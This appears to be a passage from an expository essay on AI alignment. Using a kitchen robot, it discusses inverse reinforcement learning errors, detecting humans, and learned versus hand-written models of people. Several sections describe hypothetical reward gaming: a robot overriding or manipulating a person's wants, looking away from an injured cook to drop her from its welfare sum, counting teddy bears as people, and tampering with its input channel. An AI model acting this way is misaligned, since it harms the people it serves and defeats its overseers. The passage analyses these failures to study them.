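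Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues in large part because they measure error differently. Suppose the cook values tea 0.02 more than coffee. At $\beta = 1$ she picks tea 50.5 per cent of the time. If the robot miscounts and gets 49.5 per cent, it infers that she prefers coffee by 0.02. Hong and colleagues' measure treats this as a tiny error, because the inferred values are very close to the true ones. Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the strength of preferences and compares how the inferred and true preferences rank different ways of behaving. On that scale the robot has made the worst possible error, because it has the ranking backwards.

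Skalse and Abate chose their measure because an agent that maximises a reward function acts the same way whether the numbers in it are large or small. If the reward function gets a preference backwards, the agent will act wrongly even if that preference is weak. The cook loses almost nothing when the mistake is between tea and coffee. The measure matters more when a robot can pursue a slight preference to extremes that she never had the chance to choose between.

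The second result concerns the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove in their later paper that however close the assumed factor is to the true one, the error in the inferred wants can reach 0.5 on their scale, which they consider very large. This error doesn't come from weak preferences. In their earlier paper, they had supposed that if the assumed factor was nearly right, the inferred wants would probably be nearly right too.

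The reason is that quite different wants can produce identical behaviour. Take any reward function $R_1$ and any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation a number. Then define

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the situation before the action and $s'$ the one after it. Over a long stretch of time the added terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting point. A person with discount factor $\gamma$ therefore behaves the same way under $R_1$ and $R_2$.

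Let $\gamma$ be 0.99, and let $\Phi$ be 1,000 whenever the cook is sitting down and 0 otherwise. If her true factor is 0.98, the terms no longer cancel, and a bonus of $(0.99 - 0.98) \times 1{,}000 = 10$ remains for every step that ends with her in a chair. A robot that assumes her factor is 0.99 may settle on wants that include this bonus, and nothing she does will be evidence against them. When those wants are discounted at her true factor, sitting down is worth more than almost everything else. Narrowing the gap between the two factors does not remove the problem, because a larger $\Phi$ can make the bonus just as large.

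Programmers are bound to get the discount factor at least slightly wrong, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal. Exponential discounting may also be the wrong form of rule. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically. Someone who does this may choose 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 dollars in 30 days, then take the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day arrives, a reversal that a single discount factor can't reproduce.

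Skalse and Abate also criticise two of the assumptions behind the encouraging theorem. The theorem assumes that a single set of wants fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which they say Hong and colleagues left mostly unexamined. The second complaint is a little harsh, because Hong and colleagues published a simple case in which the condition fails and ran their experiments partly to see whether their result held under natural biases.

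Limiting the wants a program may consider would help with the first complaint. In Lunar Lander, only the position of the pad could vary, so the program could not infer a strange bonus for sitting down. Skalse and Abate agree that such a limit could remove some of their negative results, provided that it doesn't exclude the person's true wants. Programmers who write a human model by hand can list the wants to consider, and this may be the best thing about writing it by hand. A short list keeps the robot from drawing absurd conclusions, but it is also more likely to leave out something the cook cares about.

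### Learning the mistakes from data

Mistakes do not in themselves stop a program from working out what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which a program inferred what biased people wanted. Some biases made the inference harder and others made it easier, as long as the program assumed the correct bias. Assuming noisy rationality with $\beta = 10$ instead reduced accuracy far more than any of the biases had.

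One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward without seeing the larger one further away. The program inferred that she valued the two about equally, because a noisily rational person would have taken that route only if the nearby reward was not much smaller.

Because a correct description of people's mistakes is so useful, researchers have tried to learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain why with the example of a graduate student. She starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several nights without sleep. She underestimated the work, as people often do. But a program that attributes her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on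 that inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for the person's planner, taking a situation and a set of wants and returning the person's behaviour. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they could not simply have the network learn the wants and the planner together, since it might have ended up modelling a person who was trying to fail. They therefore assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they first trained the program on some tasks labelled with what the person wanted. In the other, they started from the assumption that the person was close to optimal.

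Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in a small navigation task. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some took detours to avoid temptation, and others were overconfident, too cautious or short-sighted. Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less exactly than an ordinary hand-written algorithm, and this hurt the inferences more than learning the biases helped them. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, agents would need both learning and hand-written knowledge of human biases.

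That conclusion is from 2019, and half of it may be out of date. Better networks could make the planner more exact, and a learned predictor may well beat a hand-written one at forecasting what people do. But even with a better network, somebody still has to supply the extra assumptions by telling the program either what people wanted in the first batch of tasks or how close to optimally they act. In the cook's case, that means telling it that she does not want to smoke.

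False beliefs are more promising, because a program can sometimes check them against the facts. The Lunar Lander players misjudged the game's gravity, whose true value is known. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier research found that programs infer people's goals more accurately when they explicitly learn what those people believe about how the controls work. A robot could likewise notice that the cook keeps reaching for the drawer where the corkscrew used to be, and infer that she wants the corkscrew. Habits and cravings are harder, because no measurement of the kitchen can separate what she craves from what she wants.

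### When the robot can change the person

The discussion so far assumes that the cook's beliefs and wants are fixed. Byrnes's proposal also treats her as Cartesian, or roughly separable from her surroundings. But the robot is part of those surroundings and may be able to change what she believes or wants.

A robot could change a person's behavior physically, such as by putting a drug in her tea. A strictly cartesian model of her leaves out the effects of drugs and wine. A robot that planned only with such a model would have no reason to drug her, but it would misread her if something else did, because it would have to attribute the change in her behavior to what she had seen or what she had wanted all along.

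The other way is through her perceptions, which the cartesian model does include. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that may already show people manipulative adverts and then infer from the purchases that people really like the products. The boundary around the person stays intact, since only pictures and words reach her. The mistake is treating her purchases as evidence of wants that the system didn't help create.

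An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how a robot could end up deliberately changing what someone wants. The robot can either leave the person alone or override her by giving her a new goal, which she then pursues perfectly. Her behaviour after an override fits at least two descriptions. She may have new wants and be acting on them sensibly, or she may still want what she always wanted but be unable to pursue it because of what the robot did.

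Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the second description is right, and that leaving the cook alone is worth 10 by her present wants. It could instead give her a passion for folding napkins, which is very easy to satisfy. By her present wants her life would then be worth 9, because the napkins take up some of her time. If the new passion counted as what she really wants, her life would be worth 200. The robot's expected score for overriding her is

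$$0.99 \times 9 + 0.01 \times 200 = 10.91,$$

which is higher than 10. The robot overrides her although it thinks it almost certain that she wouldn't want this. It gets to choose the new goal, so it can look for one that is easy enough to satisfy to make up for the low probability.

These figures depend on the robot's uncertainty about what she wants, but removing that uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the programmers have chosen the right $h$, and the robot knows for certain that the cook wants to quit smoking. Left alone, she will smoke on four occasions out of five. The robot would satisfy her wants better by taking control and making her into someone who never smokes. As Armstrong and Mindermann put it, a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". The more mistakes the supplied model attributes to people, the more the robot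 can gain by overriding them.

To penalise overriding, the programmers would first have to define it. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that the robot overrides a person when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves her wants badly. They point out that this definition has no natural starting point, so a robot that merely fails to make the cook perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. The definition cannot distinguish leaving her cigarettes on the table from putting them there. They also acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

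Kosoy raised a similar worry in the discussion with Byrnes. Even if an AI could reliably identify a human brain, something might still "hack" the human. One remedy would be to define what an unhacked human is. Kosoy thought it might be easier to keep the AI close to actions that a person could plausibly have taken, so that it never causes a human to be hacked. That would restrain the AI without a definition of manipulation, but people manipulate one another, so an AI that stayed close to human conduct could still nag, flatter and advertise.

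## Recognising which things in the world are human

Even a perfect description of people would not help the cook if the robot never applied it to her. The robot needs some way to link the "human" item in its code to the cook at the stove and not to the teddy bear on the chair.

### From the camera to the variable

The robot can include the cook in $H$, the set of things it classes as human, only after a sensor detects her. The camera can't detect a toddler behind the sofa, and if he is also quiet, the robot has no data about him.

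The sensor data then go to a detector, a program that scores how likely part of an image or a stretch of sound is to come from a human. Suppose a home contains 4 people and 400 objects, and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time about both. It will probably find all four people, but it will also mistake about four objects for people, so about half of $H$ will not be human.

The programmers could require a higher score for entry into $H$, but this would exclude some people as well as objects. If a toddler asleep under a blanket scores 0.3 and a teddy bear scores 0.6, any threshold low enough to admit the toddler also admits the bear. Weighting each thing by its score would remove the need for a threshold, but the bear would then count twice as much as the toddler.

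Next, the robot has to work out which detections come from the same person. If the camera detects a cook's face at the stove and the microphone detects her voice, a robot that records them as two people will count her welfare twice. If it loses track of her when she bends down behind the counter, it will leave her welfare out until she stands up again. The robot has to solve these problems before it can fill in the information about her that the supplied model requires, such as where she is and what she can see.

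### The moral circle

Byrnes raised both kinds of detection error in the 2021 discussion of his proposal. An agent that applied the human model to teddy bears, an error he called anthropomorphization, would trade off human welfare against the "welfare" of teddy bears. The opposite error, which he called dehumanization, would leave the agent indifferent to some or all people.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) restates the problem as giving an AI the right "moral circle", the set of beings whose welfare it cares about. A false negative is a being that the designers wanted in the circle but the AI leaves out. The AI might then care as little about that being as most people care about bacteria. A false positive is something the AI wrongly includes and spends resources on. Both terms depend on what the designers want. Some people care about the feelings of flies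 and others don't, so a detector that ignores flies is mistaken only by some people's standards.

"Dehumanization" here can mean that the detector never recognises a person as human, or that it does but the planner bypasses the supplied human model. In 2021 Byrnes was mainly worried about the second failure. A better detector would not prevent it, but the agent needs a reliable detector even if its planner works perfectly.

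A robot can also cause detection errors on purpose. Suppose the cook has burned her hand and her welfare $u$ is −10. The robot can raise it to 0 by treating the burn. But if $H$ contains only the people the robot currently detects, it can score equally well by turning its camera to the wall, because she then drops out of the sum. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the same incentive in people. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to anyone who sympathises, and looking away relieves the unpleasantness as surely as helping does. He thinks the real puzzle is why people don't always look away, and suggests this is partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

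False positives can also raise the robot's total. If it counts a teddy bear on a cushion as a contented human with a $u$ of 5, forty bears on forty cushions add 200. Byrnes considers this incentive minor in people, but it would be strong in a robot that maximises a sum. The programmers could fix the membership of $H$ before the robot compares plans, so that no plan can gain by adding or removing members. That would stop the robot from looking away, but it would also leave out a guest who arrives halfway through dinner.

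### Six hard cases

A detector for faces, gait and voices works best on a person who is standing in the room. The cases below are harder.

| Case | What reaches the robot | What the detector does | Is a human's welfare at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cook's mother on the telephone | A voice | Fires | Yes |
| A name in a spreadsheet of hospital patients | Text | Stays silent | Yes |
| An estimate that a faulty type of stove will kill three people a year | A number | Stays silent | Yes, though nobody knows whose |
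| An actor being stabbed in a film | A face, a voice and movement | Fires | Not in the way it appears |
| A realistic humanoid robot | A face, a voice and movement | Fires | No |
| An uploaded mind | Text or an artificial voice | May do either | People disagree |

A detector that identifies a mother's voice on the telephone as human seems to have succeeded, but it can't work out where she is. If the robot places her inside the telephone, it will protect the telephone. A wounded man in a film is a harder case because the actor really is human. The robot needs more than a detector to understand that he isn't in the room, that the wound is pretend, and that he may have died of old age decades ago.

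The casualty estimate doesn't fit the formula because $H$ is a set of individuals, and the estimate doesn't identify any particular person for the robot to include. The programmers could add a separate penalty for each expected death. But then they would have to link the word "death" in a safety report to the deaths of actual people, which is the grounding problem again.

An uploaded mind is a hypothetical program that reproduces a person's brain in enough detail to think as that person did. The programmers would have to decide in advance whether the agent should treat it as human. Better sensors would not settle the question, because people who knew every fact about the program could still disagree about whether it was human or whether its welfare mattered.

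### How animals recognise their own kind

Evolution faced a similar problem, since genes have to make an animal respond to others of its species before it has learned what they are. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain innate detectors for simple signs of other people, such as faces, ways of walking and voices. Any of these can switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). His main evidence is that almost all animals behave differently towards their own species than towards anything else, since they mate, fight, herd and care for their young. The flag is a hypothesis, and he can only guess where in the brain it might be.

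He expects these detectors to be crude. A visual one would respond to simple arrangements of blobs and movement, and fall far short of a modern image classifier. He compares it to an innate detector for venomous spiders, which would also react to a centipede and miss an odd-looking spider that kept still.

Newborn babies turn to follow face-like patterns, which is consistent with this account, although a preference for such patterns doesn't show that a baby knows what a person is. Imprinting in birds shows how a rough innate rule and learning can work together. A newly hatched gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous moving thing that it meets early on, and then learns what that thing looks like. The thing is usually its mother, but some goslings followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz instead. The rule works because goslings normally hatch near their mothers. A robot that learned what humans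 look like from the first moving thing in its factory would similarly depend on that thing being a person.

Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that engineers could use ordinary machine learning to detect humans instead of copying the crude detectors people have. He is sure that good enough detectors for human speech already exist. He would tune the detectors to people alone, although he thinks people's own also respond to appealing animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice, so animals would have little protection when their welfare did require one.

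An advanced AI that grew up among realistic simulated humans would probably learn to recognise humans without a special detector, so a reader of Byrnes's earlier work doubted that it would need one. But the learned concept would be one unlabelled pattern among many. Byrnes also thinks a detector helps to direct learning, because without one a curious agent might find the arrangement of pebbles as absorbing as human language.

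### People who are out of sight

Byrnes uses spiders to explain why a fixed detector can't cover people whom the agent knows about but doesn't currently perceive. Genes can build a detector that responds to a large spider in view, but not one that responds to having good reason to believe a spider is behind the sofa, because that belief can take countless forms, all of them learned patterns.

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that if only visible spiders trigger the penalty, the learner's fear will spread to hidden spiders only temporarily. At first the learner also avoids hidden spiders, because they seem similar. But each time it knows about a hidden spider, no penalty arrives, so it gradually learns to tell the two situations apart and stops minding the hidden one. Closing its eyes would then be enough to avoid the penalty.

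The kitchen robot has the same problem with people. If its welfare term switches on only when the detector finds a face, the robot may at first care about the cook when she is in the next room, but with further training it will learn that only visible people affect its reward. It would learn even sooner that a name in a spreadsheet doesn't affect its reward, because a name has much less in common with a visible person.

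Byrnes puts some of the learning before the reward. A second program, which he calls a short-term predictor, uses the agent's learned patterns to predict whether the innate detector will fire. If $z$ stands for the active patterns and $d$ is 1 when the detector fires and 0 when it doesn't, the predictor gives an estimate $\hat d = f(z)$ and learns from the error $d - \hat d$. When $\hat d$ is high enough, the predictor can switch on the "human" signal by itself. Patterns related to the cook are active whenever she is in view, so the predictor learns to respond to them. It then also responds when the robot hears that she is upstairs.

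When the robot thinks about the cook while she is upstairs, the detector finds no face and $d$ is 0. If the predictor treated this as a correction, it would soon learn to ignore absent people. In Byrnes's account of vision, the brain avoids this by switching off the predictor's learning when a person is imagining or remembering something. The predictor still gives an estimate, but the absence of a face doesn't change what it has learned.

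This arrangement could extend the robot's concern to people in the next room, and perhaps to the mother on the telephone, but it is less likely to extend it to people listed in the spreadsheet. The predictor learns only from people the robot has seen or heard, and whether it responds to a row of text depends on how much the robot's patterns for that row overlap with its patterns for visible people. They may overlap a good deal if the robot reads the row as a person with a broken hip, but may hardly overlap if it reads the row as an entry to sort alphabetically.

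Text can also produce false positives. Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot, LaMDA, because he believed it was sentient. LaMDA had no face or gait, but it wrote like a person. A predictor that learned to respond to human conversation could make the same mistake, and could also miss a real patient known to it only by a name and a date of birth.

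The predictor also means that less of the design is written by hand. The programmers would still write the description of people, but a learned program would decide when it applied. Byrnes made a similar point about emotions in 2026. He guessed that hand-crafting an AI's concepts of human emotions would be "kinda incoherent", because relating the concepts to sights, sounds and situations is harder than listing them, and he thinks an AI has to learn how they relate.

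### When people fail to care about people

People treat one another with indifference and cruelty despite whatever innate detectors evolution gave them. Whether this is a failure of recognition is disputed. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways in which sympathy can fail. The observer may not be paying attention to the sufferer, or may pay attention without feeling that she is a person, for instance by looking only at a deformity. The observer may also see her as an enemy, see her as unimportant, or wrongly believe that she is doing well. In the last three cases, the observer may still know that she is human.

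Psychologists also use "dehumanization" broadly. They commonly distinguish seeing people as animals, which denies them traits that only humans have, from seeing them as objects or machines, which denies them traits such as warmth. In *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues explain that researchers have measured how human a group seems to others by asking them which complex emotions its members can feel. They add that hostile emotions towards a group can promote dehumanization. On this view, failing to see people as fully human does contribute to problems between groups.

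There are good reasons not to stretch the idea too far. Someone who thinks that foreigners feel less remorse than his own countrymen still knows that foreigners are people. Much cruelty even depends on recognising the victim as a person. For example, a bully who humiliates someone expects her to feel ashamed. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because schadenfreude also depends on noticing that the other person can suffer.

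Much human cruelty would continue even if people always recognised others as human, so it gives programmers less reason to distrust detectors than the word "dehumanization" suggests. The hand-written formula even has an advantage here, because it gives everyone in $H$ the same weight and has no setting for enemies, a feature Byrnes also wants to leave out of AI.

### A keyboard instead of a detector

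In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy suggested avoiding the problem of detecting human actions by giving them their own channel. For example, the AI might attend only to what a person posts on Facebook. Byrnes developed the idea using a keyboard, where every keystroke automatically counts as a deliberate human action, so the AI doesn't have to find the person's actions among its unlabelled patterns. The AI can learn to predict what the person would type in any situation, and a second channel could let her report how well things are going.

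Byrnes accepted that this avoided the problem of finding a person's actions, but he couldn't see how the AI would infer what the person wants from predicted keystrokes. Kosoy suggested using a mathematical definition of goal-directedness to infer the person's goals from their behaviour, but granted that this might require knowing what the person would have done in situations that never arose. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a further obstacle, since many different sets of wants would fit the person's behaviour even if the AI knew it completely.

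Kosoy also conceded that someone could hijack the channel. If the AI attributes every keystroke to the cook, it will also attribute to her the keystrokes of a burglar, or its own if it finds a way to press the keys. Kosoy proposed combining imitation with quantilization. The AI considers what the cook might plausibly do, ranks these actions by how well it expects them to turn out, and picks at random from the best 1 per cent, say. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as it would be if she were acting herself. If she would tamper with the channel in one choice out of a million, the AI would do so in at most one out of ten thousand. This limit is reassuring if the AI makes a few choices a day, but an AI that makes ten thousand could still tamper with the channel as often as once a day on average.

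Byrnes was more worried about capability. He expected such a system to stop improving long before unsafe designs did, because hard research involves trying ideas that the AI has never seen a human have. Kosoy replied that the AI could use any step it confidently predicted a human could take, even if it had never seen one do so, and that picking the better steps would make it more capable than the person it imitated. Byrnes answered that the important steps happen in that person's head. The AI sees what she types but not how her understanding changes in between, and he doubted that it could infer those changes from keystrokes. Kosoy considered this an ordinary case of inferring something hidden from its effects.

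Kosoy and Byrnes ended up disagreeing about mathematics that nobody has done yet. Kosoy expected researchers to find powerful learning algorithms with provable guarantees, and took the success of brains and deep learning as evidence that such algorithms exist. Byrnes pointed out that nobody has such a guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He suspected that any proof that an algorithm performs well would first have to prove that the algorithm is trying to perform well.

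A more basic limitation for the kitchen robot is that the channel identifies only the person at the keyboard. The toddler can't type, so his welfare would affect the robot only through what the typist wants for him. This may be enough for an assistant that serves one person, but Byrnes's proposal was meant to make an agent care about people in general.

### A definition of agents fixed in advance

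A reader of Byrnes's posts on brain-like AI suggested replacing the detector with exact mathematical definitions of agency and consciousness. The reader observed that simple reward code can check whether an agent is eating sugar, but not whether human flourishing is increasing. If researchers could find such definitions, however, the code could direct the AI's attention to things that might be agents, have it work out what they want, and reward it for providing that. The definitions would hold whatever the world-model looked like. Byrnes thought this sounded lovely but had no idea how anyone would write the code.

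*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses the problem of recognising humans by defining an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

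Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and lets the mouse find out over repeated trials. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts going left. It also changes direction if the experimenter alters the ice so that it usually slips the wrong way.

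From experiments like these, an algorithm can identify the decision variable and the goal variable. The mouse's rule for choosing changes in response to the ice and the cheese, which do not respond to anything, so the mouse's choice is the decision. To find the goal, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it affects. The mouse stops caring where it ends up once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, but it still responds to changes in how it gets the cheese, so getting the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer under certain assumptions.

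The test gives the right answer in some of the hard cases. If someone swaps the salt and the sugar and tells the cook, she reaches for the other jar, while the teddy bear does nothing. The actor in the film behaves the same way however the kitchen changes, while the mother on the telephone responds to news. But the cook wouldn't respond if she were asleep in her chair, and a newborn baby would respond to very little. The mouse, the company and any robot that adapts would also pass, so the programmers would still need a way to pick out the humans.

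The definition also needs a set of variables, and Kenton and colleagues assume that someone has already specified how to measure and change each one. In the kitchen, that means knowing which patterns represent the cook's choice of jar and which represent the jars' contents. The definition can then identify her choice as a decision, but it can't be used to find the patterns.

The choice of variables can even affect how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another part rates them. The system contains two agents when described in detail, but only one when described more coarsely. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent always depends on arbitrary prior commitments, such as where to draw the boundary between it and its surroundings. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*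 (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. A robot that adds up welfare over everything in $H$ might therefore count a couple cooking together as one agent or two, and might count a family business as an extra member of the family.

Programmers could accept an arbitrary rule, such as one agent per human body, if they could choose it once and keep it fixed. But the robot would then need to recognise human bodies, which is what the detector is for. If the boundaries came from the learned world-model instead, they could move whenever the robot learned something new.

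*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to judging agency by outward behaviour at all, because a good imitation would then count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues' test is stricter than observation alone, since it depends on how a system would behave if circumstances changed. A recording fails this test, but a humanoid robot that adapts like a person passes. The 2026 paper recommends examining the mechanisms that produce the behaviour, which would distinguish the humanoid from a person. However, a kitchen camera can't see those mechanisms, and a rule that required living neurons would exclude an uploaded mind before anyone had decided whether it should count.

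## Why a capable learner forms its own model of people

Even an agent that can tell which things are human may understand them as it would a complicated machine, using its own concepts. The kitchen robot could learn that the cook reaches for the salt after tasting the soup and jumps back when oil spits, much as it learns that the kettle clicks off after boiling. It would predict her behavior well without using the hand-written item called "human".

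Byrnes stated this worry briefly. Spelled out, the argument behind it has four premises:

1. The supplied model predicts people less well than a model the agent could learn.
2. Training favours better prediction.
3. Nothing in ordinary training penalises a second model of something the programmers have already described.
4. The planner follows whichever model predicts better.

If all four premises are true, the robot plans around the cook with its second model. This bypasses the supplied model, which no longer affects what the robot does. The evidence for the premises is indirect because it comes mostly from programs that predict people rather than from agents with a supplied model.

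### How a small advantage adds up

Even a slight difference in accuracy can decide between two models if the agent keeps observing. One common score for a prediction is its log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The unit is the nat. Suppose the second model scores 0.05 nats better per observation on average. That is a modest gain: where the supplied model gives the cook's next move a probability of 0.60, the second model typically gives it 0.63. An agent that applies Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between the models by the ratio of these probabilities at every observation. After $n$ observations, the odds in favour of the second model have grown by a factor of about

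$$e^{0.05n}.$$

At $n = 200$ this is $e^{10}$, so two models that started level now stand at about 22,000 to 1.

A bias towards the supplied model only delays the result. If the programmers set the starting odds at a million to one in its favour, the second model becomes equally probable after 276 observations. To keep the supplied model ahead for 10,000 observations, they would need starting odds of about $10^{217}$ to one, which amounts to forbidding the robot to compare the models.

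Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the agent treats the two models as rival hypotheses and tracks the odds of each, which a neural network doesn't do. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce error, and the error may be lowest when the network combines the models, using the learned part to correct the supplied part's mistakes. The supplied model would then keep some influence, so the agent would bypass it only partly.

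The calculation also assumes the second model is finished from the start, but a real one predicts badly at first. If it does 0.2 nats worse than the first model on each of the first 100 observations and 0.05 nats better on each one after that, it catches up only at the 500th. The gain has to continue in new situations too, and seeing the cook stir a pot two hundred times is poor evidence of how well either model would predict her behavior in a fire.

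For the cook who wants to quit smoking, the gap is much wider than 0.05. A learner that has simply counted her cigarettes puts her chance of smoking at 80 per cent, while noisy rationality puts it at 27 per cent. The learner's model gains 0.61 nats over noisy rationality per occasion, and the odds in its favour pass 22,000 to 1 after 17 occasions.

The programmers could close this gap by adding the habit term $h$ and letting the robot tune it. The supplied model would then match her behaviour exactly, so the first premise is weaker for a model with adjustable parts. But tuning $h$ would still not show whether she would rather stop, which is what the programmers wanted the model for.

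### Predicting gambles

Hand-written models should be good at predicting how people choose between gambles, because psychologists have studied these choices for decades. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) compared such models with machine learning. The hand-written model was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which starts from the average payoff of each gamble and adds four human tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending to whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret.

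The task was to predict what share of people would pick one gamble over another, using data from a 2015 competition with only 90 choice problems. The last column below converts the squared errors into a typical prediction error.

| Predictor | Mean squared error × 100 | Typical miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on the competition data alone | 7.39 | 27 |
| Best machine-learning method on the same data alone | 5.52 | 23 |
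| BEAST | 0.99 | 10 |
| Competition winner, a slightly extended BEAST | 0.88 | 9 |
| Neural network trained first on BEAST's predictions, then on people | 0.53 | 7 |

With so little data, the methods that started without a model failed badly. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) recommends starting from a good descriptive model when data is limited.

Bourgin and colleagues then collected far more data, nearly 243,000 judgments on about 13,000 problems. They trained one network from random settings and another that had first learned to imitate BEAST. With 1 per cent of the training data, the imitator's squared error was 0.016 and the other network's was 0.039. With all of it, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so the head start from decades of psychology had almost disappeared. A household robot would quickly gather 1 per cent as much data about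 the cook, and eventually as much as the full set, so the supplied model would probably improve predictions most in the robot's first days.

The best predictor in the table combines hand-written and learned knowledge. The network learned BEAST by adjusting thousands of internal numbers, then adjusted them again to fit real people's behaviour. The hand-written knowledge can still improve its predictions, but the network has no part labelled "regret" for the proposal's reward code to refer to. Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some of the original theory's interpretability.

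Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) put the same kind of data to more encouraging use. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, they trained networks under constraints that kept the results readable as psychological theories. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains that they lifted the constraints step by step, so that later networks could represent people's judgement of one gamble as depending on the other gamble on offer. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the classic theories left much of people's behaviour unexplained even after the researchers had tuned each one to the large dataset. The more accurate theory they found mixes earlier ones, in proportions that depend on the gamble. So the familiar hand-written models predict less well than learnable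 ones, but the researchers could state the improvement as an explicit theory.

### Centaur and its critics

The largest comparison covers much more than gambling. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and measured how much probability each model assigned to those people's choices.

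Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, where lower is better. Models that psychologists had written by hand for the particular tasks averaged 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues put the average gap at 0.13 nats, which gives odds of 22,000 to 1 in Centaur's favor after 77 choices. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, so a model that had learned mainly from text predicted choices almost as well as the psychologists' models.

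The gap widened when the task changed, as tasks constantly do for a robot in a home. In a game with three slot machines, the hand-written model scored 0.98 (lower is better), barely better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing. Centaur scored 0.42, although it had not been trained on any games with exactly three machines.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the hand-written models. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that psychologists usually fit such models to a person's earlier choices before predicting her later ones, and that Binz and colleagues did not. They also tried the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not been trained on this test, and a hand-written model predicted people's behavior better. So a learned model can still do worse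 than a hand-written one outside its training data, though newer language models might not do worse on this test.

Other critics deny that Centaur has learned how people think. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions that told Centaur what each experiment was about. In another test, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. A system that followed this order should have predicted people's answers very badly. But on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best, it still beat the hand-written models under both conditions. On two of the four, it beat them even when it saw only the sequence of past answers. Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. It did predict better with the true instructions, so it used them to some extent.

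*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether success at predicting behaviour is evidence of human-like mechanisms. These are strong objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they do little to weaken the argument that a learner could bypass its hand-specified human model, because a bypass requires only that the learner's own model predict better. If anything, they make the bypass look worse, since a robot could abandon a crude but meaningful description of the cook for shortcuts that predict her next move without representing anything about what she wants.

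Hand-written models can also improve. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case study in which Centaur's makers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a readable model got wrong. They repaired the readable model at those points, which made it as predictive as Centaur. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* reports a similar success with a model in which theory guided the overall structure and neural networks learned the functions inside it.

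The first premise can therefore fail in a narrow setting where researchers have time to study the errors. In a kitchen, they would have to study the errors for cooking, quarrels, illness and everything else that happens there, and keep their description of people more accurate than the model of an agent that keeps learning.

### What training rewards and what it costs

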